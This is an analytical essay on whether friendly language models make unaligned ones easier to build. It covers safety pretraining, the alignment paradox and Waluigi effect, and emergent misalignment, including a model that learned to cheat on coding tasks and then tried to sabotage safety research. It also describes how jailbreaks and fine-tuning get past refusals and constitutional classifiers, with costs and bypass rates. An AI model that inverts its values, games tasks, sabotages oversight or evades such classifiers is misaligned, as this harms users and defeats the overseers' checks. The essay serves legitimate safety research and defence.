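Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tried a version of the idea in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). Roughly, the developer labels passages of the training text as good or bad, and the model learns to predict the text together with the labels. The developer then has the deployed model produce text of the kind labelled good. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Pratyush Maini, Sachin Goyal and colleagues extended this to larger models and harder problems. *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, an enthusiastic forum post about both papers, describes two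 of the team's additions. The model learned to label stretches of text as good or bad behaviour while generating it, so the developer could steer it with the labels. The team also rewrote problematic passages or supplemented them with more moral behaviour or commentary.

According to the post, both papers compared their pretraining method with fine-tuning a finished model, and pretraining won by significant margins. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning, which the post's author describes as the most common way to align models today. His case that pretraining would beat that too is largely theoretical. He argues that reinforcement learning trains a model to exploit any flaw in the rater's judgement that earns it an undeserved score, whereas text prediction gives it no such incentive. He had also been proposing the approach for a couple of years, so his suggestion that a central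 problem of alignment may now be "basically solved" deserves some skepticism.

For the question of counterparts, the most important detail is that the training text has to include bad behaviour. Both papers found that a model does better if it learns the good and the bad kinds and how to tell them apart. Its weights therefore contain both, and the labels decide which one appears. This may make the friendly model more reliable, but it hardly abolishes the unaligned one. (Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training text is a different measure, which would weaken the unaligned counterpart along with the friendly model.)

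In the more ambitious "model raising" proposal, Aydin and colleagues want developers to rewrite the entire training text as the experience of a single character with good values. The opening of *Moby Dick*, for example, would come after a statement that "I" am reading *Moby Dick* today. Lessons about forestry would come from a kind grandfather who talks about stewardship as he explains the trees. Training would begin with simple definitions of honesty, move on to historical cases of corruption, and end with ethical dilemmas. Aydin and colleagues hope that the model's knowledge, skills and values would become so entangled that it "couldn't even function" without its values.

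If model raising worked, it would be a serious objection to the premise. Removing a friendly model's values would damage its skills, so there would be no easy way to turn it into an equally capable unaligned model. The forum discussion of Beren's post on orthogonality described something similar in reinforcement learners that don't store their goal in a separate component. But model raising is only a proposal. Aydin and colleagues ran no experiment, and they say they aim to provide food for thought. They support the idea with analogies to bringing up children and to nuclear reactors that are safe by design. But a child who is taught kindness can still grow up to be a swindler, and a model that has read everything in the first person might likewise learn to take on a different character.

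The plan for producing the text raises another difficulty. There is too much to rewrite by hand, so the proposal is to have an existing chat model do it, acting as the new model's teacher. The student is meant to be as knowledgeable and skilful as its teacher but more morally stable. However, the teacher was trained in the usual way, so it was built from a base model and may also have a helpful-only version. The raised model would therefore have an equally capable unaligned counterpart before its own training began. Later generations could learn from raised teachers, and raised models might eventually become more capable than ordinary ones, but only if developers stopped training those.

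None of these methods gives other developers a reason to stop. They all rely on the choice of training text, and a company or government with enough chips can skip the labelling and rewriting and train on ordinary text. Aydin and colleagues concede that companies may value a neutral base model, which they can adapt to many products, but ask what competitive advantage a product has if a cunning prompt can turn it against its owner. That might persuade a firm that sells chatbots to the public, but it wouldn't persuade a group that wants a model for its own use and controls who can prompt it.

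Such a group might even adopt safety pretraining. *The Best Way to Align an LLM* calls it a "dual use" advance that, given suitable text, would also help someone train a better paperclip maximiser. A malicious operator needs a model that reliably serves its own ends, and could write the grandfather's lines to produce one.

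## Does teaching a model good behaviour make bad behaviour easier to produce?

Safety pretraining works better with examples of bad behaviour, and some exposure to it seems unavoidable. A model can't reliably refuse to help with fraud unless its weights somehow distinguish fraudulent requests from ordinary ones. The reward model in human feedback training has to score dishonest answers lower than honest ones, and anyone who reverses the sign of those scores has a reward for dishonesty. So teaching a model more accurately what is good also makes the model, or the system used to train it, better at identifying what is bad.

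If teaching a model good behaviour makes bad behaviour easier to produce, friendly models help people build evil ones as well as proving that they are possible. Whether it does depends largely on how much of the distinction between good and bad a model learns during alignment, and how much it has already learned from the web.

### The alignment paradox and the Waluigi effect

West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for adversaries to misalign it. They reason that knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad, so alignment makes a model better at distinguishing the two. If training also separates this distinction from everything else the model has learned, an adversary may be able to reverse it and leave the model's knowledge and skill intact. West and Aydin call this sign inversion.

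West and Aydin illustrate the argument geometrically in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column. While a model works on an answer, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In their picture, the points that lead to good answers in a weakly aligned model lie close to those that lead to bad ones, so a fixed shift in one direction has unpredictable effects. In a strongly aligned model, the points form two separate clusters, and the same shift reliably leads from one to the other. West and Aydin think adversaries could exploit this sharper distinction through a model's internal states, its prompts or its outputs. The clusters are an illustration, and the column doesn't measure them in models with different amounts of alignment.

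Cleo Nardo (2023) had already made a similar claim in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. According to Nardo, once you have trained a language model to have some property, it becomes easier to get it to show the exact opposite. The effect is named after Waluigi, the nasty counterpart of the amiable Luigi in Nintendo's video games.

Some of Nardo's reasons concern the text that models learn from. Rules tend to appear near violations of them. For example, a forum that bans discussion of pink elephants has probably had trouble with people discussing them. Stories also tend to give a hero an opponent with the opposite traits, so a description of the hero helps predict the villain.

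Nardo's other reason is that once a good character has been specified, specifying its opposite takes little extra information. A character can be described as a list of traits with a value for each, such as polite (+0.8) and racist (−0.7). Explaining what politeness is takes a great deal of information, but changing a plus to a minus takes very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a character has five traits, and that each takes 20 bits to specify and one more bit for its sign. Describing the villain from scratch takes 105 bits. If training has already specified the five traits in order to produce the hero, describing the villain takes only five more bits, one for each sign.

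West and Aydin worry about an adversary who deliberately turns a friendly model into a malicious one. Nardo worries about that too, but also conjectures that a chatbot will turn bad by itself if a conversation goes on long enough, which is closer to the rogue kind of evil. West and Aydin also claim that the more aligned a model is, the more vulnerable it becomes, whereas Nardo mostly compares a model before and after training.

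A reply on LessWrong, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, points out that most properties have no exact opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher might be a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist. The only obvious opposite of a chatbot that answers every question with "plant :3" is a chatbot that doesn't.

A more damaging objection in the reply is that, although "kind" is hard to define from scratch, a model trained on much of the web has already learned what "kind" and "unkind" mean. Most of the 100 bits in the example above therefore come from training done before alignment starts, and teaching the model to be kind gives very little help to someone who wants to make it unkind. The reply concedes that the effect might still hold for an elaborate character that takes a lot of training to produce. It adds that counting only the sign changes omits the work of overcoming the character that the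 developer trained.

### A model as a mixture of good and bad

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give this argument some mathematics. They treat a model as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Let a be the weight of the bad component before the conversation starts. Text in the conversation shifts the weights, because some text is more typical of one component than of the other. In a simplified version, each new piece of text is r times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. After n such pieces, Bayes' rule gives

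odds of the bad component = a/(1 − a) × r^n

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.001 and r is 2. Ten pieces multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, which brings them from about 1 in 1,000 to roughly even. If better alignment cuts a to 0.000001, reaching even odds takes 20 pieces. But if the same training also makes the two components easier to tell apart, raising r from 2 to 4, ten pieces are enough again.

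| Weight of the bad component (a) | Pieces for even odds if r = 2 | Pieces for even odds if r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 10 |

A small value of a provides little protection. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer only doubles the amount of text needed, and no value of a above zero makes the model completely safe. Wolf and colleagues prove a more careful version of this result. In their version, r is roughly e^β, where β is a lower limit on how strongly an average sentence from the bad component favours that component over the good one.

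The proof makes some substantial assumptions. Any source of text can be written as a mixture, so that step needs no assumption. But Wolf and colleagues also assume that the bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. The simplified formula further assumes that every piece has the same r. The result also covers only the next sentence the model produces, whereas a person who wants help with a long fraud needs the bad behaviour to last and to be competent.

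Wolf and colleagues also find that a model's own good replies make bad behaviour harder to produce. A refusal is more typical of the good component, so it has an r below 1 and lowers the odds of the bad component. A user who argues with a chatbot over many turns therefore needs more text in total than one who sends a single prompt.

The same mathematics casts doubt on Nardo's conjecture that long conversations end with the bad character. Nardo argues that one rude reply rules out the polite character, whereas a polite reply never rules out a rude character who is pretending. Nardo cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which users saw turn hostile in early 2023 but never saw turn friendly again. But drawing text from a mixture is the same as picking one component at the start and letting it write everything. If nothing the user writes favours either component, the chance that the bad one is writing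 stays at a, however long the conversation lasts. Bing's failure to recover shows at most that hostility persists once it has begun, perhaps because the hostile replies stay in the text the model is continuing.

The mixture model supports the alignment paradox only if human feedback training raises r. With r fixed, a better-aligned model always takes more text to misalign, as Wolf and colleagues themselves point out.

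"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" gives some evidence that it does. Nobody can extract a bad component from a real model, so the experiments used versions of Meta's Llama 2 fine-tuned to show a particular bad behaviour as stand-ins. On the two behaviours tested, β, which measures how distinguishable the bad component is from the rest of the model, was about five times larger for the chat model than for the base model. The paper describes this as a hint and leaves the matter as an open conjecture. West and Aydin cite it as theoretical and empirical evidence for their dilemma, which seems too strong for one family of models and two behaviours.

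Even if the fivefold figure is right, it doesn't tell us whether the chat model is easier to misalign overall. The number of pieces needed for even odds is

n = ln((1 − a)/a) / ln r

and β plays the part of ln r. A fivefold rise in β therefore cancels a fivefold rise in the top half of the fraction. If the bad component has a weight of 1% in the base model, the two effects cancel when training cuts it to about one in ten billion. A smaller cut would leave the chat model easier to misalign than the base model, and a larger one would leave it harder. The experiments don't settle which of these happened, although Wolf and colleagues do say that base models take little effort to provoke into bad behaviour.

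### What happened when someone flipped the sign

Sign inversion has happened at least once by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes training a version of GPT-2 on people's ratings of its text. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever the raters would like least. The researchers had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. It stayed fluent because the bug also reversed the penalty for drifting away from ordinary text. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after it finished.

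Three years later, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company did something similar on purpose and reported it in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Their software designed molecules and normally avoided those it predicted to be toxic. For a conference on the misuse of science, they made it favour those instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons. The researchers didn't make any of them.

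These cases confirm the basic mechanism. A system that scores good behaviour also scores bad behaviour, so it can be used to train for either. In the drug case, the dangerous guidance came from a component that the company used for safety, much as the alignment paradox predicts.

But in both cases the people who flipped the sign, or whose code did, controlled the scoring system and the whole process around it. Someone who uses a hosted model or downloads the weights of an open one doesn't normally get its reward model.

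The 2019 model also shows why the opposite of good behaviour is often useless. A fraud ring wants a model that follows its instructions carefully while harming other people, not one that produces the text OpenAI's raters liked least. To get that, it would have to keep most of what the raters rewarded and reverse only a little. If a reward model combines usefulness and harmlessness in a single score, the ring can't reverse one without the other. The drug company had a separate score for toxicity, so reversing it left the rest of the software working as before. A separate reward model for harmlessness would be more useful for the ring to steal, though collecting its own ratings might still be easier.

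### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it behave badly on questions that had nothing to do with programming. The training data paired 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. On a small set of selected questions, about a fifth of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, whereas none of the original model's were. The effect disappeared when the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. So the effect apparently depended on the assistant harming a user who trusted it, not on the flawed code alone.

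Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI and showed that it also occurs outside code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned each copy of the model on either the correct or the incorrect answers and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Under their fairly strict definition, a misaligned response had to either show malicious intent to harm or control people, or encourage illegal or unethical acts.

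Copies trained on correct answers remained aligned, while those trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong ones. Reinforcement learning had the same effect when an automatic grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. This is notable because a reward is a single number, which contains far less information about how to be evil than thousands of written examples do.

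Other groups have found the effect in smaller models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews results across the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of open-weight models. Owain Evans, who helped discover the effect, told Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that larger models have the problem too, although he thinks researchers don't understand well how it changes with size. He also described an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks then tried to sabotage safety research.

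Emergent misalignment resembles the rogue kind of evil more than the kind that refuses nothing. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, an affected model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while its answers to open-ended questions get worse. Such a model would be a poor tool for a fraud ring, because it might suggest robbing a bank when asked for a business plan and still refuse to help with the fraud.

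### Why does bad behaviour spread?

Evans's leading explanation is that a chat model plays a character, the helpful assistant, and that fine-tuning changes that character. Text from the web contains many people who are malicious in general, but very few who are kind and honest about everything except Python code. When the training data shows the assistant sabotaging a user's program, the model can fit that data more easily by making the assistant bad in general. Evans said this explanation is incomplete, because neural networks can also learn very narrow habits.

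Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad fine-tuning and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening them. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other leading features related to sarcasm. o3-mini also sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in the reasoning it wrote before answering.

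Persona vectors, which a team including Evans introduced in 2025, are a simpler way to find a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how they work. Researchers start with a description of the trait, such as malice, and have the model produce some answers that show it and some that don't. They average the model's internal states for each group and subtract:

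v = average state with the trait − average state without it

Adding a multiple of v to the model's internal state strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The textbook presents this mostly as a tool for developers, who can monitor a model's character or correct unwanted changes without retraining it. Evans compared it to a dial, but acknowledged that researchers can have some control over malicious behaviour without knowing everything the model has learned about evil.

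This is about as close as current research comes to West and Aydin's picture of a direction that leads from good to bad. But finding such a direction in a chat model doesn't show that alignment created it. There is also evidence that the change is more complicated than turning on a single evil persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a study in which a prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data predicted how harmful the answer would be. The pattern was different when researchers instructed a model to play an evil persona. If fine-tuning only turned on that same persona, the two patterns should have matched.

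### What the model already knew

A base model can learn what bad behaviour looks like without safety training, because the web contains many examples of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns misaligned personas during pretraining and that later fine-tuning strengthens them. Consistent with this, the text that most strongly activated their toxic persona feature came from ordinary web pages.

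Evans described an even more suggestive experiment to Qureshi. His team fine-tuned a model on 90 facts about a man's life, such as the music he liked, that together matched Adolf Hitler. None of the facts was political or objectionable. The model began to give its name as Adolf Hitler and to express his political views, which appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning only had to indicate which character to play, since the model had already learned about Hitler in pretraining. The team got similar results with American presidents, including some who appear much less often on the web.

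*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, to predict how aligned its answers to each question would be afterwards. The prediction worked with both the pretrained model and the version trained to follow instructions, so at least part of the pattern was present before instruction training. This doesn't show that the earlier activity caused the later behaviour, and the overall correlation between a model's scores before and after fine-tuning was only tentative.

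Alignment could still sharpen the distinction between good and bad, or attach it more firmly to the assistant character. But the argument that a model must learn about evil to be good is much weaker if the model has learned about evil anyway. For language models, it would apply fully only if a developer removed the bad material from pretraining and then put it back to teach refusals.

A model can also know how to behave badly without being disposed to do so. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 using multiple-choice questions in which one answer was plainly misaligned. When researchers told the model that it was a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, it chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time. When they asked it to indicate which answer a misaligned AI would choose, it picked that answer 99% of the time. In the second case GPT-5.2 was only predicting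 what another AI would do, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 itself would have been easy to make misaligned.

### Could someone turn an evil model good?

If alignment and misalignment lie at opposite ends of one direction, training should be able to move a model either way along it. Wang and colleagues tested this on a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score down to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, brought the score to 0.5%. Evans expects good behaviour to spread from a narrow field to a broad one much as bad behaviour does.

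This weakens the idea that goodness is peculiarly fragile. By the same reasoning that friendly models imply evil ones, a capable evil model would imply a friendly one. A malicious developer might even find its model drifting towards decency after some careless fine-tuning on helpful advice. (Nobody seems to have tried this with a model that someone had thoroughly trained to be malicious from the start, so it may be harder than repairing GPT-4o.)

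Good and bad behaviour are less symmetrical in practice. Evans pointed out that developers want a model to behave well in a very particular way almost all the time, whereas a model can be bad in many ways. If a billion people use a chatbot every month, a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously bad behaviour affects many of them, while a fraud ring can still use a model that is occasionally honest.

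Corrective training may also fix less than it appears to. Evans's team trained a model on recipes that were normal except for the seafood ones, which contained something poisonous. Most of the data was good, and the model answered ordinary questions sensibly, but when asked how to make money in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The team found that, similarly, a model given corrective fine-tuning could pass standard tests but still misbehave on prompts that resembled the original bad examples. Even in Wang and colleagues' experiment, some kinds of bad behaviour were still above their original levels when the corrective training ended.

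### Are better-aligned models easier to invert?

No one appears to have run a clean test of the alignment paradox. Researchers would give several copies of one base model different amounts of safety training, then push them all towards the same bad behaviour and record how much effort each took. The paradox would hold only if the copies with the most safety training ended up worse, or took less effort to become equally bad. It wouldn't be enough for their behaviour to worsen faster, since a better-behaved model has more room to get worse.

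The closest evidence in favour comes from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They found that the more deeply a model has been aligned, the faster it returns to its pretrained behaviour when trained further, an effect they call rebound. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the experiment. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but deteriorated faster when then trained on bad ones. The effect was stronger in larger models.

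The details of this result point to a different explanation from the paradox, although the two sound alike. Ji and colleagues found that performance falls quickly until the model is back near its pretrained behaviour, then much more slowly. They attribute this to the amount of text in each stage. Pretraining uses vastly more text than alignment, so further training disturbs the effects of alignment first, as a weak spring stretches more than a stiff one when someone pulls on both. If alignment had made bad behaviour easier to produce, one would expect further training to carry the model well past its pretrained behaviour. The rapid part of the fall seems instead to be alignment wearing off. This is a problem for anyone who relies on safety training to survive retraining, but it doesn't make the friendly model a better starting point than the base model for building an evil one.

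Wang and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of safety training, because they repeated their experiments with helpful-only models. Helpful-only GPT-4o became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version after ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice. With reinforcement learning, helpful-only o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than its safety-trained counterpart. The alignment paradox predicts that the safety-trained model would become more misaligned in both cases.

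The comparison is imperfect. The helpful-only GPT-4o already scored 7% for misalignment before anyone fine-tuned it on bad advice, mainly because of a few narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. The helpful-only o3-mini still refused some requests. Both had also learned to be useful assistants, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether instruction training makes a model easier to invert. It also compares only two levels of safety training, so the paradox might still appear at a higher level than OpenAI used in 2025.

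## Whom do refusals and safety classifiers stop when the developer keeps the model?

Most people who use a chatbot cannot retrain it. A fraudster among them has to use the model as it is and get past whatever checks the developer has added.

In a December 2023 essay, Narayanan and colleagues argued that model alignment, by which they mainly meant training on human feedback, stops only some of the people who might do harm. They made three claims, each about a different group.

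Alignment most helps ordinary users who mean no harm. Narayanan and colleagues claim that it has largely solved the problem of chatbots producing toxic text for people who didn't ask for any. Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released its Galactica model and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. People could still get offensive text out of ChatGPT, but they had to try, by writing a prompt that got past its safeguards, known as a jailbreak.

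The essay's second claim is that alignment is pointless against adversaries who can write code or have even a small budget. A government can train its own model, and a scammer can pay someone to retrain an open-weight one. The open models of 2023 were already good enough for scams and disinformation, so even a worldwide ban on new ones would have come too late. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that defenders should protect the attackers' targets, such as social media or software with security holes.

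That leaves casual misusers, such as a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. The essay claims that alignment helps against them, as one defence among many. The teenager uses a finished product and won't install and modify a model. Narayanan and colleagues compare alignment here to content moderation on social media, where a single failure usually does little damage. They accept that the comparison doesn't hold for a chatbot with access to somebody's email, or for models that act with more autonomy.

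The essay's claim about skilled adversaries is mostly that they don't need to defeat a hosted model's safeguards because they can use a different model. This is convincing for scams, which don't require the best model. It is much less convincing for work that only the best models can do, since even a well-funded weapons programme may have no substitute for them. The essay also sets aside filtering by a second model, which has produced much of the progress since 2023.

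### How a safety classifier works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Anthropic developed. The system starts with a list of written rules for what content to block and allow. (The list is called a constitution, but it is separate from the one that sets out Claude's values.) For chemical weapons, the rules block content about acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and allow content about high-school chemistry and common medicines.

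A helpful-only model then writes requests and answers for each category, so Anthropic uses an unaligned model to build the safeguard. Software translates and rewords these examples and combines them with known jailbreaks, to make the collection more varied. Two more language models learn from the results. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer while the chat model is writing it, and after each fragment it estimates

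p = P(the whole answer will be harmful, given the text so far)

If p rises above a threshold, the system stops the answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but interrupts more harmless ones. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the chat model.

### What the tests found

Anthropic first had people try to break a prototype. It invited 405 testers, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all the harmful requests in a field. Testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody submitted a single jailbreak that got all ten answered with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. The most successful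 tester got six answers at full detail, using several jailbreaks.

However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version with a longer list of permitted content and a new threshold, covering only chemical weapons. They tested it automatically on kinds of jailbreak attempts that they had kept out of its training. The chat model gave harmful answers to 86% of the attempts with safety training alone, and to less than 5% with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the system by 23.7%.

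Sharma and colleagues built the test from jailbreak techniques and removed prompts that didn't work on a helpful-only model. The sample doesn't include people who simply type a harmful request, so the 86% doesn't mean that safety training usually fails. The result suggests that training a model to refuse does little against people who have studied jailbreaks, and that classifiers stop many of them.

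A smaller comparison, on prompts that the human testers had written, shows how much each safeguard helped. The helpful-only model gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because testers had often changed a question's meaning while trying to disguise it. Safety training lowered this to 14%, adding a classifier on requests lowered it to 2%, and adding a second classifier on answers lowered it to 0.5%.

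Even a small rate of false alarms matters when nearly all users are harmless. Suppose that ten conversations in a million are about building a chemical weapon. If a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.38% of the rest, it will block nine or ten harmful conversations and about 3,800 harmless ones. Chemistry teachers will be blocked more often than most users. The developer can't sensibly ban everyone it blocks.

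In January 2026, Anthropic reported on a replacement for the 2025 design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). In further tests of the 2025 design, testers sent 695,000 queries and found 13 serious bypasses. A bypass counted as serious if it got more than five of eight weapons questions answered at half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and those four took an average of 27 hours to find. One weakness was that the classifier for answers wasn't given the request, and some answers look innocent on their own.

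The new classifier therefore checks each answer together with the request. Testers found two serious bypasses in 226,000 queries. Only one, which took 100 hours to find, worked on all eight questions. The rate of serious bypasses fell by half, but there were so few that two equally strong systems would show a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The new design is probably better, but these counts alone don't establish that.

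Checking everything this way was expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues added a cheaper first check called a probe. The probe takes the numbers that make up the chat model's internal state, x, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The chat model has already computed x, so this costs almost nothing. Only exchanges that look suspicious go on to a larger classifier. The final system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and cost less than a fortieth as much as checking every exchange with the full classifier. (That classifier cost about half as much again as the 2025 design, so the saving over the older design is more than 25-fold.)

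In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Attackers may still have had partial successes, because this standard is harder to meet than one requiring half the detail. Bounty hunters had also failed to meet it against an intermediate version, but experts outside the bounty programme then found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. A system that withstands one group of testers may therefore still fail against a stronger group.

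Getting past a safeguard can also make the model's help worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two kinds of attack on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one and 32% under the other. An amateur who can't tell which answers are wrong would get little from such help. But the loss of accuracy varied a good deal, and better attackers can apparently avoid most of it.

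### How long experts need

Anthropic designed those tests and had an interest in the results. Government tests have been less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of tests in which staff posed as attackers. They found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

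The effort needed to jailbreak a model did rise. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for questions about biological misuse on one leading model. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak. The institute doesn't name the models and expects that a novice would take far longer.

That fortyfold increase comes from one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's team of attackers, put the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Protection depends mostly on how much work a company puts into it, and companies have put most of that work into preventing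 a few kinds of catastrophe, so defences against fraud are probably weaker than defences against bioterrorism.

More recent figures don't show a further jump. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Davies's team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This doesn't show a decline either, because the seven-hour figure was for a different subject. The hours also leave out the work done by software. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As software does more of the searching, an expert's time becomes a poorer measure of how hard jailbreaks are to find.

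In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, measured the cost of jailbreaking four leading models with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search had cost more than $14,200 without finding one for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

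These results divide Narayanan and colleagues' second group in a way they didn't anticipate. In 2026, somebody with a small budget and public knowledge could defeat the safeguards on two of the four models but not the other two. A skilled team willing to invent new methods could probably defeat all four, since FAR.AI describes its test as a floor and the British testers have never failed. An attacker whom Fable turns away can also try Grok, so strong safeguards on one service help most when its rivals have them too, or when its model can do something theirs can't.

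### What else a hosted service can do

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can monitor what happens after a jailbreak succeeds, or after many have failed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several safeguards for the chat model, beginning with training the model to refuse. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity on sensitive subjects and can interrupt an answer. Other software scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe output, and automated systems look for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal.

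Counting a user's flags across conversations helps with false alarms. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations, and the errors are independent. A harmless user who has 100 conversations then has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more flags. Someone hunting for a jailbreak will collect far more than three. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests of the newer designs, testers sent more than 100,000 queries for every serious bypass they found. A bounty programme has good reason to let people keep trying, but a commercial service can suspend them. The independence assumption is weak, because a chemistry teacher's false alarms, for example, will come in clusters, so a person should probably review an account before the company closes it.

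A ban achieves little if the user can easily open another account, which is one reason to check who customers are before giving them the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI reserves GPT-5.6's most sensitive abilities in computer security and biology for people it regards as trusted defenders, much as Anthropic does with Mythos. Such checks exclude anonymous amateurs more reliably than they exclude criminals with a respectable front company or a stolen login.

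Fine-tuning is harder to supervise, because a customer who retrains the model may remove its refusals. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) cites work from a Stanford laboratory in which fine-tuning attacks got past the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and GPT-4o in 57%. A developer can withhold fine-tuning, offer it only to vetted customers or screen customers' training data. It can also keep running its classifiers on the altered model. Fine-tuning doesn't change a classifier outside the model, although one that uses the model's internal state might become less accurate.

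If three safeguards each missed one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes were independent, only one request in a thousand would get past all of them. But a disguise that gets past one safeguard is more likely to get past the next. Sharma and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the real gain. Adding a classifier on answers stopped about three quarters of the tester prompts that still succeeded with a classifier on requests.

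Safeguards have more chances to stop a long project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a weapon takes N steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the best tester's success rate. If every step needs a detailed answer, the chance of getting all of them is 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. The model somewhat overstates the protection, since an attacker who can't get one step from Claude may find it in a textbook or from another chatbot.

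Developers can also repair a hosted model. OpenAI says that when someone reports a jailbreak, it reproduces the attack, adds a defence and tests again. It spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks automatically and planned to continue after release. Speed matters because an expert who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with people who could never have found it. If finding one costs $14,000 and 500 people use it before the developer closes it, the cost is $28 per person. If only five people use it, the cost is $2,800 each. The difficulty an amateur faces therefore depends on how quickly jailbreaks spread and how quickly the developer closes them, and the seven hours an expert needs are a poor guide to it.

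Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a similar goal. Help Net Security reports that he wants developers to keep searching for new attacks until finding one costs more than attackers can spend, and to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He has published a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt defeats them, though the proof doesn't help anyone find that prompt.

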